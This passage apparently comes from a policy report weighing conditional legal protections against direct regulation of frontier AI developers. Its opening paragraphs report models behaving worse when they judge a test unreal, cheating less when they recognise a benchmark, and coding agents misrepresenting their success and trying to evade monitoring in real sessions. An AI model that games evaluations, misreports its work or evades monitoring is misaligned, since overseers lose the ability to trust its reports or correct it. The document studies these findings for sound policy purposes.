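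A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons this way. A legislature should adopt the same rule, or developers could dismiss any failed test by arguing that the model knew it could do no harm.

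A small experiment by peralice suggests how large the effect can be. The researcher gave Fable 5.2 a task on which it was known to cheat. Adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut cheating from 34 to 7 percent. The same line cut cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single artificial task. But if Fable 5.2 recognised Gray Swan's test and reacted as strongly, its 4.1 percent there would correspond to about 20 percent when it did not recognise a test. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the score alone cannot rule it out.

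The problem probably extends beyond Anthropic's models. In one set of UK AISI experiments, all the models could tell test scenarios from records of real use when asked. Anthropic has looked for the same ability inside its own models, and in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 it connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not report how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A law could require developers to run each test with and without clues that it is a test, and could cap the difference between the scores.

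Another approach is to measure how a model behaves in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. An agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of them and made a severe attempt to evade monitoring in about 2 percent. This evidence is more relevant to customers than a test score, but it is available only after release and could easily miss a rare catastrophe. Customers would also have to let someone read their sessions. The approach suits a protection that the developer must continue to qualify for after release.

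### Updates and modified models

Closely related models can behave very differently. In Gray Swan's test, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs, more than twice the rate of Gemini 4 Neon, although Gray Swan's reports on the two models are dated only six days apart. A certificate should therefore cover only one version of one model.

Developers update their models too often to repeat every test each time. A certifier could run a short test after each update and the full test only if the score has changed by more than, say, one percentage point. It should compare each score with that of the last fully tested version, not the previous update. Otherwise a developer could raise the cheating rate from 2 to 8 percent in twelve steps of half a point and never trigger a full test.

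Customers can also change a model by giving it new instructions or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not withstand fine-tuning. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retest the versions its customers make. Because the developer of an open-weight model can't do this, a certifier would have to try to remove the safeguards before release, perhaps with a budget of $100,000. If the safeguards still worked, the developer could keep its legal protection even if a customer later spent $10 million to defeat them.

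### Certifiers paid by the companies they assess

A certifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to approve that developer's models. Evidence of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to have their pollution audited but chose and paid the private auditors themselves. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that auditors under this system reported 7 percent of factories above the legal limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent were above it.

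For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment method. An audit of an AI model would also be harder to recheck than a reading from a factory chimney.

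AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks AI developers not to own or govern the evaluators who work inside their companies, do other significant business with those evaluators, or make any payment depend on what they find. Financial auditing, which Fathom offers as a model for AI, shows why other business matters. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. It approved Enron's misleading accounts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

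Some developers accept similar rules. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. But these evaluators have access only with the developer's permission, and the developer could choose someone else after a critical report. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported continuing doubts about the independence and science of AI evaluation.

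The Gujarat system would deal with much of this. Developers would pay a state fund, which would assign the certifiers and pay them the same fee whether the model passed or failed. The law would guarantee the certifiers' access. The state would have to assign certifiers within each speciality, so that cybersecurity experts did not assess biological risks. There may be too few qualified groups for this to work soon.

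### Whether the government would carry out the denial

Even when the evidence is conclusive, officials may not want to punish a company whose models they use. After the September 11 attacks, American telephone companies helped the National Security Agency monitor communications without warrants, and customers sued the companies. Congress gave them retroactive immunity in 2008, and a federal judge dismissed dozens of the lawsuits the next year. An AI developer that had helped the government in a crisis might expect similar treatment.

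Governments sometimes act against important suppliers. In November 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency barred BP, a major supplier of fuel to the military, from new federal contracts after the company agreed to plead guilty to crimes over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The ban lasted until March 2014, but existing contracts continued, so the military did not have to replace BP immediately.

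A smaller penalty can be a stronger threat if officials are more willing to use it. Suppose losing every legal protection would cost a developer $5 billion, but officials depend so heavily on its models that there is only a 5 percent chance they would withdraw those protections. The expected loss is $250 million. If a penalty would cost the developer $1 billion and officials had a 50 percent chance of imposing it, the expected loss would be $500 million. A legislature could therefore withhold protection from a developer's new models while keeping it for the models that agencies already use.

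Letting courts decide also makes the threat to withhold protection more credible, because an injured person or a rival does not need an official's permission to raise the developer's failure. This approach is limited because Congress can change the law while a case is under way, as it did when it gave the telephone companies immunity.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts what the government can demand in return for a benefit, even one it did not have to offer. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California denied a property tax exemption to veterans who refused to declare that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Supreme Court ruled for the veterans, partly because the state made them prove they qualified. Putting the burden of proof on an AI developer is therefore legally riskier when the condition concerns speech than when it concerns security.

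*Matal v. Tam* (2017) involved something closer to a withheld legal protection. The trademark office refused to register the name of a rock band, The Slants, because the law barred the registration of disparaging trademarks. Although the band could still use the name, the Supreme Court struck the rule down because it penalised a viewpoint. But in *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), the Court upheld a rule against registering a living person's name without consent, which applied whatever the trademark expressed. A government therefore has some freedom to withhold a protection on grounds related to speech, as long as it doesn't favour one opinion over another.

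Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models and the text people create with those models, but not the weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program. The courts treated the program's source code, which other cryptographers could read, as expression, but the appeals court did not extend this to the version that only instructs a computer. Weights resemble that version because people cannot read them as they read source code. The decision does not bind other courts.

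If this is right, a condition that developers encrypt their weights or test for hacking abilities should raise little difficulty. Mark and Scher expect that even a law requiring government approval before a model's release would probably survive, and a condition on a patent or a liability shield restricts developers less. A condition on what a model may discuss would be much more vulnerable. Courts would probably strike down a law that gave a liability shield only to models that refused to criticise vaccines, because it would favour one opinion. A ban on giving working instructions for a biological weapon would be easier to defend.

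Conditions that require disclosure can also raise a free speech objection, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could cite this decision to challenge a requirement to explain its model's treatment of political topics. It would have a weaker case against having to publish how often the model cheated in a test, because that is a matter of fact.

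## Compared with direct regulation

A government that can tell whether a frontier developer has the required safeguards could withhold a legal protection if it lacks them, or could directly order the developer to adopt them. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all chosen direct orders. Congress was considering bills that would let federal officials block a dangerous model.

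### The direct rules in December 2026

| Law or bill | Status | Outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
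| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Not required by the law itself | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July version | Not passed | Yearly | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking a stop order |

The three state laws follow one template. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. They normally have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Each developer chooses its own limits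 on risk, so it could obey the law with a weak plan.

Only Illinois requires an outside auditor to check compliance. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), this duty and the duty to publish a plan both begin in January 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

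The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to be in this group. The European Commission can fine a developer or order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

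In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a rapid hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

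*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill and that Obernolte is not formally on the new version. Its two rivals are now the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before release. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

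The White House has preferred voluntary agreements to direct regulation. An executive order in June set up a voluntary review of new models but gave the government no power to block them, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The resulting framework remains unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). If the companies keep these pledges, a liability shield offered in return for hiring an auditor would reward them for something they had already done.

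The fines differ greatly in size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $183 million a day, so a $1 million fine is roughly eight minutes of its revenue. The proposed $10 million daily fine is 5 or 6 percent of a day's revenue, and the EU's maximum would be about $2 billion. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that authorities might collect several fines under the state laws in one day, but even twenty would be small compared with spending $200 million on safeguards. The state laws are about as weak a financial threat as refusing a patent to a developer that doesn't want one, though a company may still obey them to protect its reputation.

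### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than direct regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do. Suppose a safeguard costs each of two developers $50 million. It would prevent $200 million of expected harm at one and $10 million at the other. If a regulator can't tell them apart and orders both to adopt it, they spend $100 million to prevent $210 million of expected harm, a gain of $110 million. Under strict liability, only the first developer would adopt it, for a gain of $150 million.

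That result assumes that the first developer can pay. If its assets would cover only a tenth of the harm, the safeguard saves it only $20 million, so it won't spend $50 million on it. Liability then achieves nothing, and the regulator's clumsy order is better. The same happens if the developer can pay but nine in ten victims never manage to sue.

Liability usually costs less to administer than direct regulation, because courts get involved only after an accident, while inspectors must also visit companies that would never have caused one.

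By these tests, liability suits most ordinary AI harms. A business that loses $5 million through a model's bad advice knows it has suffered a loss, and a frontier developer could easily pay. Regulators would need an enormous staff to inspect every use of AI in advance. Lawsuits work less well when a fault costs a million people $40 each, since hardly anyone would sue over $40. Victims could sue together only if the terms of service let them. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) proposed law on catastrophic harm would bar forced arbitration and liability waivers, and the same bar would be useful for small losses.

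Liability is less suited to catastrophes, because no developer could pay for $1 trillion of harm and victims might never prove that a model helped the attacker. Inspection would be cheap by comparison, because there are so few frontier developers. If examining each of ten companies cost $10 million a year, the total would be $100 million, a tenth of the expected yearly harm from the one model in the earlier example.

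The remaining test, knowledge, has a mixed result for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill describes developers' access to design choices and test results as "functionally exclusive". But a law can require developers to share this information, and governments know more than AI companies about weapons and hostile states. Shavell thought that controlling risk well would generally require both liability and regulation.

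His tests apply only partly to patents. The threat of refusing a patent is no weaker when a developer has little money or victims would find it hard to sue. But officials have to decide in advance which safeguards are adequate, and they bear the cost of checking even if no accident happens. Refusing patents therefore makes the same demands on officials as regulation does, but doesn't give them the power to stop a developer from going ahead.

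Compulsory insurance can involve insurers who understand a risk better than the government does. Nuclear insurers, for example, judged the danger of reactor accidents more accurately than the government. Insurance also pays victims up to the limit of the policy. It does nothing about harm that never leads to a claim, because neither the insured company nor the insurer has to pay for it.

### Speed and the cost of mistakes

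Direct action can be very fast once the government has the power to take it. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the models from all users to avoid breaking the rules, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. No lost patent or insurance policy is known to have changed a frontier developer's conduct so quickly. But the withdrawal also cut off American customers, although export licences concern foreign users.

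A mistaken stop order could be very expensive. If a model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, suspending it for 45 days would cost the company about $4.1 billion, and its customers would lose more than that. Whether the order is worth it depends on how often officials are right. A 1 percent chance of preventing $1 trillion of harm would give the order an expected benefit of $10 billion. At 0.1 percent, the benefit would fall to $1 billion, and the order would do more harm than good. Wrongly refusing a patent worth $100 million would cost its owner at most that amount, but even a correct refusal wouldn't take a dangerous model off the market.

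New regulatory powers can take years to arrive. Illinois's audits are more than a year away, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A law that withheld protections would also take time to pass, and its effects would be even slower, because a patent condition affects only later inventions and a lawsuit can only follow an accident.

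### Information and the chance to prevent harm

Some direct rules don't require officials to know much. Under SB 53, they mainly check whether a company did what it promised. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require much more knowledge, because outside verifiers would have to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either.

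Making a patent or a liability shield conditional on adequate safeguards avoids none of this difficulty. Ordinary liability avoids part of it, because the legislature doesn't have to list the precautions in advance. A court still has to work out what the developer should have done, but by then it knows what went wrong.

The Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability would encourage developers to make models safe before release. It probably would for harms that developers could afford to pay for. But a developer that underestimates the danger, or expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it, may release an unsafe model anyway, and a regulatory order can stop that release. The FRONTIER Act would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which many conditions on sales and contracts would not.

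### Reach abroad

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. A condition on a liability shield could reach foreign sellers in the same way. But withholding a protection puts no pressure on a company that would lose nothing without it. Refusing American patents to DeepSeek, for example, would have taken nothing from it in 2025. A direct rule could still forbid American companies to host an untested Chinese model, though neither approach could stop someone in another country from downloading the model's weights.

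### Political support

Withholding protections might seem easier to enact than regulation. In September 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Later that month, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

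The record in the states suggests that direct regulation is easier to pass than a liability shield. The shield in Illinois's SB 3444 stalled, while SB 315 became law with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. California passed SB 813 only after removing its shield. Shields are easy to attack because they limit victims' legal claims. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers publish and follow safety plans, which is a form of direct regulation.

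Federal politics has also changed. The Institute for Law & AI (2026) reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos helped persuade Trahan. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. A Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have overridden state laws. None of the three bills before Congress in December overrides stronger state laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto.

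### The best case for withholding protections

If nobody yet knows which safeguards work, an agency with the power to forbid models might insist on useless tests for years, and the largest companies, which can afford its procedures, might come to influence it. Withholding a liability shield relies mostly on existing courts and creates no licensing agency. It also lets a developer act on what it knows about its own model. Suppose a required test would delay a release by a month, at a cost of $670 million, and the developer has good evidence that the test is pointless for its model. The developer can give up a shield worth $100 million and release the model, whereas an order would make it waste the $670 million.

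This is a good argument as long as the developer pays an amount roughly equal to the harm its choice causes others. Liability comes close to this when the developer can afford the damages. The argument doesn't support refusing patents, because a patent's value is unrelated to the harm.

### The best case against it

If the law withholds protections but doesn't prohibit development, a developer that is wrong about the danger is as free to proceed as one that is right, and overconfident developers are the most likely to do so. The people at risk from a biological attack have no say in that decision. Making the developer pay more to proceed doesn't make an attack less likely, and a later court judgment can't undo one.

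Withholding protections also avoids less bureaucracy than it appears to. California and Ohio designed schemes in which the state would recognise or license private verifiers, and a patent office that applied a safety condition would need its own experts. Withholding some protections also creates new dangers. Thieves have more reason to steal a model that lacks trade secret protection, and an uninsured developer may be unable to compensate its victims.

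For catastrophic risks, these objections are decisive against using withheld protections alone. They are much weaker against using them to back up an order.

### When breaking a rule costs a protection

A law can order developers to adopt safeguards and also provide that those who disobey lose a protection. If p is the chance of a fine and F is its size, the decision rule becomes

c < p × F + q × min(V, S)

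where c is still the cost of the safeguards and q the chance of losing the protection. Suppose the safeguards cost $200 million and a $3 million fine is 80 percent likely. The fine contributes only $2.4 million. If the developer also has a 50 percent chance of losing a protection that is worth $500 million and has no cheaper substitute, the total rises to $252.4 million, and the developer complies. A fine of a little over $250 million would have done the same, so a legislature willing to set one that high doesn't need the combination for this purpose.

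The combination helps when private people can enforce it, since an attorney general may not want to fine a company whose models the government uses. In many American states, a victim can already use the breach of a safety law as proof of negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. SB 315 gives private people no right to sue over a violation alone, and it isn't clear how much weight courts will give a violation in an ordinary negligence case. A legislature could settle this by requiring courts to presume a developer negligent if it skipped a required test and the danger the test covers then caused harm. The EU's new product liability rules include a similar presumption.

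Liability grows with the harm, whereas a fine for skipping a test is the same whether the test would have found a minor fault or a way to make a pathogen. Liability also compensates victims. Withholding patents has neither of these advantages over regulation.

Contract law offers another useful way to combine the two approaches. The Future of Life Institute proposes voiding every contract that shifts a frontier developer's liability for a catastrophe. A legislature could instead void these contracts only while the developer is breaking a safety rule. A developer that skipped its yearly audit would then have to bear losses it had passed to its customers. This penalty would not make the developer's weights easier to steal or leave victims unpaid.

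The loss of protection has to be proportionate to the breach. If a company reports an incident after 80 hours instead of the required 72, taking away a protection worth $1 billion would be so harsh that a court might look for a way to avoid it. A severe loss could also discourage honesty. A developer that discovers a theft of its weights might rather risk a $3 million fine for hiding it than report the security failure and lose its liability shield. The law should therefore punish concealment more heavily than the failure.

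The SAFE AI Act combines regulation with liability but keeps the two independent. It would let the government block a model and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer that followed every rule could still be held liable, so it would have a reason to do more than the rules required.

### Results of the seven cases

Only the coastal law had a large measured effect on the activity it was meant to discourage, and some of the construction it discouraged moved to neighboring areas. Deletion orders and the insurers' AI exclusions are looser comparisons, because neither involved a government withholding a protection from a lawful activity.

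| Case | What was withheld | Substitute | Measured effect | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal barriers | Federal flood insurance, infrastructure money and most disaster aid | Private insurance, and help from states and counties | 83 percent fewer buildings per acre than on comparable land | 37 percent denser building in neighbouring areas |
| Russian oil | Western insurance and shipping for oil sold above the price cap | The shadow fleet | G7-linked tankers' share of crude exports fell from 29.2 to 20.3 percent when the price passed the cap, but Russia kept exporting | More old tankers with doubtful insurance |
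| Atomic weapons and human embryos | Patents | Secrecy; stem cells made without embryos | None identifiable for weapons. Patent applications for all kinds of stem cells fell after Europe's 2004 refusal, but the cause is uncertain | Difficulty funding commercial stem cell research |
| Ownership of AI models | The right to keep a model, through deletion orders | Retraining on lawful data | None measured for frontier developers | Possible losses for businesses that rely on a deleted model |
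| Websites and sex trafficking | Part of their immunity from lawsuits and state prosecution | Foreign websites | No statistically significant change in reported trafficking, though the estimate is imprecise | Lawful services closed, and some sex workers reported more violence |
| AI liability bills | A new liability shield, unless developers met conditions | Going without a shield, as developers do now | None measured. Illinois's shield stalled and California removed its own | Possible loss of precautions that fear of lawsuits encourages |
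| AI insurance exclusions | Cover for harm from generative AI | Developers' own funds; specialist policies | No good evidence of safer frontier models | Uninsured losses for businesses that use AI |
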